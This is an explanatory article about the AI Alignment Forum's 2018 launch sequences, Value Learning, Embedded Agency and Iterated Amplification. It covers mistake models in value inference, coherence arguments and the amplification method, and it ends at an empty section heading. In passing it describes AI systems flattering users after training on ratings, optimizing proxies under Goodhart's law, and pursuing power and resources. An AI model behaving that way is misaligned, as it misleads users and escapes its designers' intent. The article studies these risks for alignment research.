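# The AI Alignment Forum's introductory sequences: Value Learning and the other reading paths of 2018

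## The Alignment Forum's 2018 launch and its plan for newcomers

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss the technical side of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team behind LessWrong, an open discussion site about reasoning and AI, built the Forum and launched it on 29 October 2018 with three sequences: *Embedded Agency*, *Iterated Amplification* and *Value Learning*. A sequence is a set of posts that an author arranges to be read in order. The team hoped these three would bring newcomers into the field. Because the organizers wrote down that hope beforehand, the sequences are a useful case for studying whether a fixed series of research posts can draw people in.

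### Some terms

Definitions of alignment vary a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) uses "alignment" to mean ensuring that AI behaves as intended. A 2015 welcome post, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, quoted on its blog, adds the typical way of failing, in which the machine ends up "stuck on some proxy for the real goal". For instance, a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings may get one that flatters them.

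The sequences constantly use three more terms. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the introductory article *Utility function*, an agent assigns 8 to eating chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. A gamble's expected utility is found by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. A coin flip between chocolate and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so the agent would rather have vanilla for certain, at 5. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the expected utility rises to 5.6 and the agent prefers the gamble. Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent's preferences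 follow expected utility. Actual people typically do not behave this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

Much of *Value Learning* concerns the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. For example, a customer who orders vanilla may like vanilla best, or may have missed the chocolate on the menu.

### From one research programme to a shared site

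The Forum had a predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use. It was for technical discussion of the problems in MIRI's research agenda. The title of one early post, "Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality", suggests how much visitors already needed to know.

By 2018 the people running the two sites wanted something broader. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, gave two reasons. First, parts of the old site's design made it hard to maintain and even harder to bring in new researchers. Second, agent foundations, roughly the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, was only one approach to alignment, and researchers taking other approaches also needed to be in contact with each other. The two teams had spent several months discussing whether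 to build a new forum on LessWrong's code. The beta opened on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, and a few administrators decided whom to invite during the beta. The finished site replaced the old one when it opened in October, and the LessWrong team imported the old site's posts.

### Two audiences on two sites

The Forum's first aim was to give researchers a place to talk. In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, Habryka, Pace and colleagues put the number of people working in the field at 50 to 100, and the Forum's membership at about the same. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but a website could offer faster and more thorough peer review. Alignment research already appeared in several places, including the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind, but they complained that none of these suited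 discussion among the whole group, and that where discussion did happen, nobody could be sure what everyone else already knew.

That complaint is in tension with the second aim, because a site where people can assume a lot of shared background is comfortable for researchers but hard for anyone else to follow. Yet Habryka, in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, called easier entry for new people "one of our core goals", and split the work into better introductory content and easier ways to join the discussion.

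The team's answer was to copy everything. Each post and comment on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and one account works on both sites. At launch only members could post or comment directly on the Forum, while on LessWrong anyone could reply. A newcomer's way up went like this:

1. The newcomer writes a comment or post on LessWrong.
2. A Forum member who thinks it good enough promotes it, and it then appears on the Forum as well.
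3. From then on the newcomer can vote on Forum content and collect Forum karma, a reputation score separate from the ordinary LessWrong one.
4. If members promote the newcomer's work often and vote it up, the software automatically recommends that person to the moderators as a possible member.

The team expected membership to grow slowly, so few newcomers would reach the last step. Three years later, the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* still put the number of members who could post without review at 50 to 100, and warned that working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. From August 2021, however, non-members could submit work directly to the Forum and get a decision within three days.

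Copying gave newcomers full access to the reading, but whether they got answers depended on researchers checking LessWrong. During the beta, one user asked whether Forum authors would see replies there or mostly ignore them. One reply predicted that most authors would check, though with less interest than they took in comments from fellow members. Another user objected to the markers that set approved Forum contributors apart on LessWrong, complaining of "even more explicit status stratification". When beta invitees were asked how the link with LessWrong would affect their contributions, only one expected to contribute less. On a scale from 0 (less) to 6 (more), where 3 meant no difference, the median answer was 3 and the mean was 3.7.

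### What the researchers wanted to read

That question came from a survey of people invited to the open beta, 34 of whom answered. The team also asked them to imagine a Forum with one post a day and say how often they would want to see each kind of content. An answer of 1 meant once a year, 3 once every month or two, 4 once every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts.

| Kind of content | Mean answer (1–5) |
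|---|---|
| New theory, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning work, typical of OpenAI or DeepMind safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer packaging, explanation or summary of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal work on interesting topics of doubtful relevance to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
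| Interesting technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Ordinary forecasting of when and how general AI will arrive | 2.2 |

(CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.)

New theory scored 4.4 and explanation 3.7. Each step on this scale is a large jump in frequency, so respondents wanted new theory roughly two to three times as often as explanations. Explanations still ranked fourth of eight, but they were not what would bring respondents to the site, and the site needed these people in order to have any content.

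All the respondents were invitees. Nobody surveyed newcomers, so there are no matching figures for what they wanted. Given the choice of respondents and the team's rule of thumb that anything one would bring up with a colleague in the lab belonged on the Forum, the team seems to have built it primarily for working researchers. The launch sequences were the main thing it offered everyone else.

The 34 respondents predicted that together they would write about one post a day. The team planned to release the sequences at about the same rate for six to eight weeks, so in its first two months the Forum might publish as much introductory material as new work from those members.

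### The three sequences, and two meanings of "curated"

*Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about and act on. *Iterated Amplification*, which Christiano (2018) of OpenAI partly wrote and partly compiled, describes how to train an AI by having it repeatedly imitate a human assisted by copies of the current AI. *Value Learning*, written and compiled by Rohin Shah of CHAI, investigates whether an AI system could infer what people want from data about them.

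The rate of one post a day applied to the three sequences combined. MIRI planned to release *Embedded Agency* over one week, starting on launch day, while Christiano planned a post every two or three days. Each sequence covers one approach to alignment, and no fourth series compared them, so a newcomer who wanted to know which approach was most promising had to read all three and judge.

"Curated" has two meanings on these sites, so a post can belong to a curated sequence without ever having been a curated post. A curated sequence is one that has a place in the featured part of the Forum's library. In June 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's page *The Library* listed twelve, including all three from the launch, separately from the much longer list of community sequences. A curated post is a single post that LessWrong's moderators have picked out for extra attention. According to *1/9/2018 Update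 Frontpage Views* (2018), the moderators in January 2018 discussed candidates, moved their choices into a section that changed slowly and so was easier to follow, and left a comment explaining each choice.

### How Shah designed a reading path

Shah published a preface to *Value Learning* a few days before the first post, explaining how the series came together. The first half was mostly a collection. Shah gathered what seemed the best public writing on ambitious value learning, the idea of inferring from human behaviour a utility function good enough for a very capable AI system to maximize, and added a narrative to connect it. When a reader asked for a bibliography, Shah answered that there wasn't really an outside literature to list, since most of the posts were reposts of the relevant blog articles. Shah had not yet written the second half or settled how the series would end, and said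 the rest would "hopefully" follow after a break.

The series was meant from the start to teach the ideas behind one approach to alignment and to give existing researchers a quick reference, with the main arguments in one place where people could find and discuss them. Shah began each post with a note on what it covered and who should read it. These notes help a researcher who wants one particular argument, but they are less useful to a beginner than they look because, as Shah warned, the posts build on one another and many points make no sense out of order.

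Shah asked readers for only a passing familiarity with machine learning, not including deep learning (the training of large neural networks). As an example of the expected level, Shah gave the statement that training picks a model's parameters "to maximize the log probability that the model assigns to the observed dataset". This means that training adjusts the model's settings to make the collected data look as likely as possible. Shah said it was unclear how a reader without this background would fare. The arguments felt intuitive to Shah, who could no longer remember what it was like not to have a machine-learning researcher's intuitions.

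In the comments, a reader asked why that sample sentence used the *log* probability, and others explained. If the data points are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and with many data points it becomes too small for a computer's usual number formats. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ, which a computer can handle. Since the logarithm rises whenever the probability rises, the same parameters maximize both. One reader cautioned that when averaging over uncertain cases, maximizing the expected log probability is different from maximizing the expected probability.

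This was the kind of exchange Shah hoped for. The series had no exercises, and the community was supposed to make up for that. Shah suggested that readers post a short summary of a post's main point, describe something that confused them, or help someone else who was confused. For reading alone, Shah advised going slowly, paragraph by paragraph, and trying to disprove each argument until it was clear what the post conveyed. This applied even to the theorems, because someone who changed how a theorem framed its problem might escape its conclusion. The first half was supposed to take readers close to the frontier of conceptual work on the topic, so a reader who found a way around one of its arguments might well have opened a new line of research.

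This is a demanding way to learn. Trying to refute an argument works well for someone who can tell a real refutation from a misunderstanding, and a newcomer often can't. The answers in a textbook or the teacher of a course would help them check. Shah promised to help where possible but could not commit to answering most comments, so other readers had to do much of the teaching. They easily answered the question about logarithms, but judging whether a newcomer had really found a hole in a theorem would take someone who knew the field. Many people who did were reading on the Forum, where a newcomer's comment would appear only if a member had already promoted it.

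## Rohin Shah's Value Learning sequence

*Value Learning* has three parts. In the first, Shah collects arguments that ambitious value learning is very hard. In the second, he examines the reason for attempting it, the belief that an advanced AI must be maximizing some utility function, and argues that the usual arguments for this belief do not support it. The third part covers more modest kinds of learning.

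Shah wrote the first and last posts of part one. The four posts between them are reposts. Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and Jacob Steinhardt each wrote one, and Steinhardt wrote the other with Owain Evans. Shah wrote almost all of parts two and three.

### Ambitious value learning

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah says the approach is meant to solve the "specification problem", which is the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it. He therefore assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and unlimited data. Researchers can put a person into any simulated environment, with fake memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. These assumptions are so generous that if the approach fails under them, faster computers and bigger datasets won't make it work.

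The closest existing technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the system finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL instead infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Much IRL research aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. Ambitious value learning is supposed to exceed it. This is difficult because, to do better than people at getting what they want, a system has to know which of their actions were mistakes.

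Christiano's repost has the title "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". The easy version is the one in which we already know everything the person would do in every situation, in other words their whole policy. Armstrong's repost, "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…", shows why even that is too little. Take a person who always picks tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

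| Utility of tea | Utility of coffee | How the person chooses | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks whatever has the highest utility | Tea |
| 0 | 1 | Picks whatever has the lowest utility | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Picks tea out of habit | Tea |

An AI that wanted to please this person would serve tea under the first explanation, coffee under the second, and either under the third. Watching more choices doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices. Asking doesn't help either, because the answer is also behaviour, and someone who reliably acts against their own preferences would ask for the wrong drink. Any utility function can be made to fit any policy by pairing it with a rule for choosing that produces the observed behaviour. That rule is the mistake model, and we can't determine which one is right from the data alone.

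It is implausible that someone likes coffee and always picks tea, but preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, makes the problem worse. Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces everything the person would do. Any explanation consists of a utility function and a rule for choosing, which together must reproduce that same behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than K. The habit explanation is about as short as possible, because it sets every utility to zero and runs the program. The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to mark where the person's wants end and their mistakes begin, which the behaviour doesn't contain. Turning any explanation into its opposite takes only a minus sign in front of the utilities and a swap of "highest" for "lowest", so simplicity can barely separate a theory of what someone wants from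 the theory that they want the reverse.

The AI's designers have to specify by hand a model of the mistakes people make. The reposts by Steinhardt and Evans concern what happens when that model is wrong. A statistical model can predict well and still be wrong about its hidden quantities, and in inverse reinforcement learning the hidden quantity is what the person wants.

Suppose someone spends nine evenings out of ten on their phone and the tenth reading a novel. A common mistake model treats people as noisily rational, with the chance of choosing an option proportional to e^u, where u is its utility. Odds of nine to one then put the phone's utility above the novel's by ln 9, about 2.2. But suppose instead that the person picks up the phone without thinking on 87.5% of evenings, and on the other 12.5% makes a noisily rational choice, picking the novel four times in five. The novel still gets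 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 of all evenings, but its utility is now higher than the phone's by ln 4, about 1.4. Both models would fit even a million evenings of data equally well. If the second is correct, an AI using the first would wrongly conclude that the person wants more time on the phone, and would help them get it.

An exchange under *What is ambitious value learning?* shows how hard it is to avoid such assumptions. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that a person with different life experiences would have different values, so simulated lives with fake memories might not reveal one consistent utility function. Dai suggested that the AI first find out how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn from only those preferred lives. Shah replied that this also contains a mistake model, roughly that people may be wrong in everything they do except when they talk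 about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most and possibly good enough, but Dai didn't think it was true even in Dai's own case.

The exchange leaves some hope, since an AI with a slightly wrong model of human mistakes could still produce a very good future. But nobody in it offered a way to check how wrong the model is, and Shah thought the remaining routes to ambitious value learning were quite difficult.

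### Goals and utility functions

Part two starts from an argument that seems to make this difficult task unavoidable. If people could reliably exploit a superintelligent AI, the AI could notice the weakness and fix it. An agent that nobody can exploit must look like an expected-utility maximizer, and a powerful maximizer with even a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Safety therefore depends on getting the utility function right.

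The second step rests on coherence arguments. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap coffee for tea, another to swap tea for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for coffee. After three trades it has the drink it started with and three fewer pennies. The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), is that an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.

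In Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the reply is that *every* agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Take any policy at all. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let a be its next action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and any other behaviour scores less. The same construction caused the trouble in part one, where a suitable utility function could explain any behaviour.

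In the comments, a co-author of an earlier paper that used the same construction supplied a small correction to the formula. Suppose a robot's policy leads it to walk into an off switch after three steps, for a total of 3. If it sidesteps the switch at step one, it loses the point for that step but could then follow its policy for ten more steps and collect 10, so the original policy does not maximize the total. The correction is to give the agent 0 at every step after it departs from the policy. Shah agreed and explained that the post had assumed an agent that runs forever, for which either version works.

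Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches. Another is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Both maximize a utility function of the kind above, and there is no particular way to exploit either, but neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense of trying to bring something about. Shah adds that such an agent might even be intelligent, since it could contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose an action.

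The construction depends on assigning utility to whole histories. A hiker who walks a loop ends up at the starting point, so the effort is wasted if only the final location counts, but not if the hiker wanted the walk. Coherence would rule out more behaviour if utilities were assigned to snapshots of the world, but Shah sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI's preferences would take that form.

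Shah claims only that mathematics doesn't force an intelligent AI to be goal-directed, which is a narrower claim than readers often suppose. Shah accepts that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would probably be goal-directed, because anything people could write down would be fairly simple. Shah also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, as the next post discusses. The reason AI systems pursue goals matters in practice. If mathematics forces every superintelligent AI to pursue a goal, people can influence only the goal. But if AI systems pursue goals because people build them that way, people could try to build something else that is equally useful.

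### Objections and replies

Hardly anyone disputes the construction itself, but critics have mostly asked whether it refutes anything people believed. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post about a year later as part of LessWrong's look back at 2018, agreed that the VNM theorem and its relatives don't imply goal-directed behaviour. But Kosoy read Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder whose writing Shah had linked to, as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximization is the right way to model it. The post deliberately didn't dispute this weaker claim. In a separate review, also written a year later, Shah answered that readers came away from such talks and essays with the stronger impression, whether or not the authors intended it.

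Kosoy also argued that a system able to protect the world from unaligned AI would have to make sophisticated long-term plans, which Kosoy considers almost the definition of goal-directed behaviour. Shah offered Google Maps as an example of a planner that finds routes for people without trying to gain power or resources. Kosoy thought the comparison irrelevant, because Google Maps works inside a model that its programmers gave it, while a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world and would learn from it that resources are useful. Kosoy didn't think having a human carry out the plans would help either, because a human who can't understand them acts as an extension of the machine.

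Kosoy makes the stronger argument in the exchange about Google Maps, though knowing that resources are useful is different from trying to get them.

Shah has since moved somewhat closer to Kosoy's view. Kosoy had read the series as recommending that we solve alignment by doing without goal-directed AI. Shah doubted ever having believed that, and certainly no longer believed it. When writing the series, Shah had also expected that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning would not produce general AI. By the time of the review, Shah thought that route more likely to succeed, and so thought powerful systems more likely to be goal-directed.

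Shah still defended the mathematical point, with a further argument. In a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly, the VNM theorem would require little more than transitivity, meaning that an agent that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. AI would presumably be just as dangerous in such a world, but nobody could derive the danger from transitivity.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, shifted the question from logic to probability, since coherence might make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. Grace asks whether an agent's actions fit the preferences it actually has inside, not whether an outsider could invent preferences that fit. Grace imagines an assistant bot that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going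 only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. Some strange utility function would fit these choices, but if the bot really just wants a good membership and more money, then it, or its makers, have a reason to fix it. Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before and pursuing it with less waste, which makes it more goal-directed. Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and humans have remained incoherent for a very long time.

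Replying to Grace, Shah accepted most of this. They agreed to distinguish weakly having goals, where outcomes have some influence on decisions, from strongly having them, where an agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence may push an agent from weak goals to strong ones. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals, and questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. The title of Shah's post now uses "entail" instead of "imply", a change Rob Bensinger suggested because "imply" can mean "make likely" in everyday speech.

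Richard Ngo was less satisfied. He thinks utility relates to real goals much as health points in computer games relate to real health. Game characters die when their health points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about these points, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with the most health points would get nowhere. Until someone can say which internal features of an agent count as its preferences, the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes has no clear meaning. This is a serious gap in her argument, although the gym example suggests that we can sometimes recognize a conflict between preferences without a general theory of them.

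*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that any theorems show agents must maximize expected utility or else follow strategies that are plainly worse than others available to them. Both sides had mostly accepted that such theorems exist.

More recently, Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Shah's post misses how the argument works in practice. He argued that reinforcement learning grades outcomes, so training would weed out an agent that traded in circles, along with any exotic preference for histories full of circular trades. One commenter replied that someone must first show that the AI cares about outcomes, and only then does it follow that a very capable AI will seek power and resources. The commenter agreed that training on outcomes is a perfectly good way to establish the first step, but said it is a premise about how developers build AI, and no coherence theorem contains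 it. To show that the premise can fail, the commenter described a classroom stock market whose pupils care only about making prices spell out their favourite numbers, and so would pass up easy profits. Another participant answered that those pupils would soon run out of money, and that traders who behaved coherently would then dominate the market.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether the phrase "coherence arguments" covers claims about training. Yudkowsky's comment does supply the kind of empirical premise that Shah had said was necessary. That premise is better supported now than it was in 2018, because developers now train AI systems based on whether they complete long tasks. The theorems don't establish whether a system trained this way cares about outcomes beyond its tasks.

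### Narrow value learning

An AI that doesn't have to maximize one overall utility function can learn narrower preferences. A scheduling assistant might learn that its user hates meetings before nine without learning what the user wants from life. Part three covers this narrow value learning. Its arguments are looser than Armstrong's, and it is closer to a survey of options than a set of results.

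One theme is continual feedback. An AI that learns a utility function once and then acts on it forever has to extrapolate to situations that nobody imagined when it was learning. Shah argues that any system meant to produce good outcomes over the long term must keep using information about people.

An AI that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to seek information about it. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants some old photos deleted, worth 10, and a 40% chance that deleting them would be a disaster, worth −20. Deleting them has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking first bothers the user, which counts as −1, but the assistant then deletes the photos only if the user wants that. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the assistant asks. At 99% confidence, deleting at once is worth 9.7 and asking only 8.9, so it deletes them without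 asking. This is fine if the confidence is justified, but an assistant with a bad mistake model can become 99% sure of something false, and then the problem from part one returns.

Shah also considers having AI systems learn norms, the shared rules about what people should and shouldn't do. A house guest can avoid reading the host's letters without knowing everything the host values, and an AI might similarly carry out a task within limits it has learned. Developers could also train human overseers to give feedback that leads the AI to behave well, as companies train the operators of other complicated machines.

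The closing post, from February 2019, returns to the argument that seemed to make ambitious value learning unavoidable. Shah compares a superintelligent AI with a pocket calculator, which would have looked very intelligent to people who had never seen one. Knowing how a calculator works gives better predictions than describing it as pursuing the goal of giving correct answers. From that description, we should expect it to answer 8 to 5 + 3 even after someone has hit it with a hammer. Shah warns that the post's strong claims are impressions and that many researchers would probably disagree with them.

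Shah called the series "somewhat misnamed" because two of its ideas apply to any alignment proposal, whether or not it involves learning values. One is the need for continual feedback from people. The other is the mistake model, which is the assumption every system that learns from people makes about how to interpret what they do. Shah wants researchers to ask what each proposal assumes.

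## Embedded Agency and Iterated Amplification

Of the other two launch sequences, *Embedded Agency* surveys gaps in the theory of agents, while *Iterated Amplification* describes one method of training AI systems.

### An agent inside its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote all of *Embedded Agency* while working at MIRI. They begin with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choices are events in that world like any others, the world is too big to fit in her head, and she is made of parts that she could improve or that could start working against her.

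Standard theory describes agents like Alexei. Garrabrant and Demski's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so one with a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI itself is not computable, so it is never part of any environment it considers.

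Emmy's situation gives rise to four problems, which the series takes in this order:

| Problem | What Emmy has to do | An open question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Choose, when her choice is itself a fact about the world | What would happen if she did something she can prove she won't do? |
| Embedded world-models | Reason with a model small enough to fit in her head | How confident should she be in a mathematical claim she hasn't had time to check? |
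| Robust delegation | Build, or become, a smarter agent that keeps her goals | How can she trust reasoning she can't follow? |
| Subsystem alignment | Keep her own parts from working against her | How can she search for a solution without the search producing a rival agent? |

"Embedded Agency" has no formal prerequisites, and its cartoon opening is easy. But it soon uses Bayes' rule, Turing machines and mathematical logic, so a reader unfamiliar with them will have to take several arguments on trust.

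### The five-and-ten problem

The best-known puzzle in the series comes from decision theory. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and the rules of its world, in which its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. Before choosing, it spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof where x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

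It seems obvious that this agent will take the 10. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. With enough time, the agent finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The first half of S is now true, because the agent took the 5 and got 5.
4. The second half is true as well. In standard logic an if-statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent didn't take the 10.
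5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much from its own source code.
6. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, says that anyone who can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

More thinking doesn't help, because the error appears only when the agent searches for long enough. The example depends on the agent's lopsided rule of taking the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 if it doesn't. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and takes whichever bill they support, gets the 10 in this simple world. But if the payout rule is rewritten to be harder to predict while still paying the same amounts, the shortest proof can again be misleading.

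Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent usually evaluates an action A by calculating the probability of each result B given that it takes A, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take A, this is 0/0. The agent could occasionally act at random to learn what happens, but it can draw the wrong conclusion from the results. Suppose someone applying for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can predict the applicant's normal behaviour. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. If the applicant concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and made a habit of it, the interviewer would predict the thefts and not hire them.

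People pick up the $10 without any trouble, which Garrabrant and Demski take as a sign that human decision-making involves something nobody yet knows how to write down. They don't expect future AI systems to lose money this way, but they worry that developers will build powerful systems while still confused about basic concepts such as what an agent could have done instead. They say they haven't tried to settle whether safe AI requires clearing up these particular confusions, so the series gives newcomers a stronger case that the problems are interesting than that they are urgent.

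### From choosing to trusting

Each of the four problems leads into the next. In one card game, Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25 cents each time. She does better by committing in advance to hide every card, even though showing a low card looks better once she has drawn it.

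Updateless decision theory recommends doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to. That earlier self would have to foresee every situation, which Emmy's mind is too small to do. The series therefore moves on to world-models, and then to how Emmy can trust a later self who has learned things she can't anticipate.

Robust delegation includes Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes for it. One partial remedy is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a set of actions that people trust on average, instead of taking the action with the highest score. If the average error in the scores is c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.1 points, that limit is 1 point when choosing from the top 10% and 10 points when choosing from the top 1%. Choosing more selectively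 may therefore give better results, but it weakens the guarantee. Robust delegation also includes value learning, the subject of Shah's sequence.

The last problem, subsystem alignment, includes a warning about testing. Suppose we want a program that prints only 1s, and we can't read its code. Some programs print 1s for an extremely long time and then print a 0. The longest such delay among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length, so in the worst case no practical amount of watching can show that a program is safe.

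A reader who finishes the series can say where the standard theory of rational agents fails and recognize these problems in later papers. The series offers few solutions and no exercises. Under *Embedded Agents*, the first illustrated post, one reader asked what percentage of the alignment problem the series covers, a reasonable question for a newcomer and one that is hard to answer from the text.

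### Three versions, and what came after

Garrabrant and Demski published the work in three forms. The hand-drawn sequence is the shortest. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* gives the longer argument as a single post, and a paper from early 2019, with an abstract and a list of references, lightly rewords that post. For example, the paper changes the opening from someone who wants to build a robot to someone who wants to design an AI system. The drawings are the easier introduction, but readers need one of the longer versions to check the step involving Löb's theorem.

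When someone read the sequence matters more than which format they read, because the authors substantially updated all three formats in August 2020. In Bensinger and Demski's *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency*, Demski explains that the old version often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain". The updated paper also refers to 2019 research on mesa-optimizers, which are systems produced by training that themselves search for ways to reach some goal.

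MIRI no longer employs the team behind the series. MIRI (2024) reported that its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group, before deciding to part ways with the team. A commenter writing for MIRI said the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter still thought the work was worth having. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) described losing much of the first half of that year to the decision and then to job hunting and grant applications.

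The sequence's four problems remain open, and research continues on a small scale. In *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, Demski reports grants and donations covering 2025 and 2026 and two new papers on how an agent can trust its later selves. The first treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. The second assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, which is closer to Emmy's position. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on this kind of problem. It lists a recent agent foundations paper by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, on how AIXI-like agents fail when embedded.

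### The amplification loop

Paul Christiano compiled *Iterated Amplification* while at OpenAI. The sequence has a preface and 22 posts, of which Christiano wrote 20 and Ajeya Cotra and Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote one each. In the preface, he recommends a working knowledge of machine learning, statistics and online learning (learning from data that arrives bit by bit), and some familiarity with other alignment research. This is more than Shah asked for, although Christiano adds that readers could dive in and skip what they can't follow. A newcomer later posted a question under the preface, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*

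The posts come in five parts: the problem, the intuitions behind the method, the method itself, what remains to be done, and possible ways of doing it. Christiano thinks the intuitions may be more important than the scheme. He says some readers might prefer to start with the third part. Four posts in that part describe variants of the same idea, and he suggests concentrating on whichever is clearest and skimming the rest.

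The method is for questions too hard for a person to answer or even to judge, such as which of two public transport designs a city should build. It works as follows:

1. A person splits the question into smaller ones. How much would each design cost? Whom would it serve badly? What could go wrong?
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an overall answer, making value judgements along the way, such as how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth.
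4. Developers train a new AI to give that overall answer by itself.
5. The new AI replaces the old copies, and the loop starts again with harder questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. The basic method is to train M repeatedly to imitate Amp(M). At first M answers at random, so the person has to answer alone. Once M has learned to imitate the person's simplest answers, the person can use M to answer slightly harder questions, and M then learns to imitate those answers too.

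Suppose every question splits into ten, and M can already answer the simplest kind. In the first round, the person combines ten of M's answers, and the new M learns to give the result in one step. In the second round, each of the ten answers combines ten simpler ones, for 100 in all. In the third round, the result draws on 1,000 of the simplest answers. A team of people would need 111 members (1 + 10 + 100) just to split the questions and combine the answers, but the person never reads more than ten answers at a time. If the training is good enough, the final AI behaves approximately like the whole team.

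*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents amplification as a way to avoid specifying a mistake model, the problem in the first part of *Value Learning*. What people want enters the method through how the person combines the answers. In Shah's terms, this still involves a mistake model, since it assumes that a person with good help and small enough questions makes few serious mistakes.

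### The 2018 experiment

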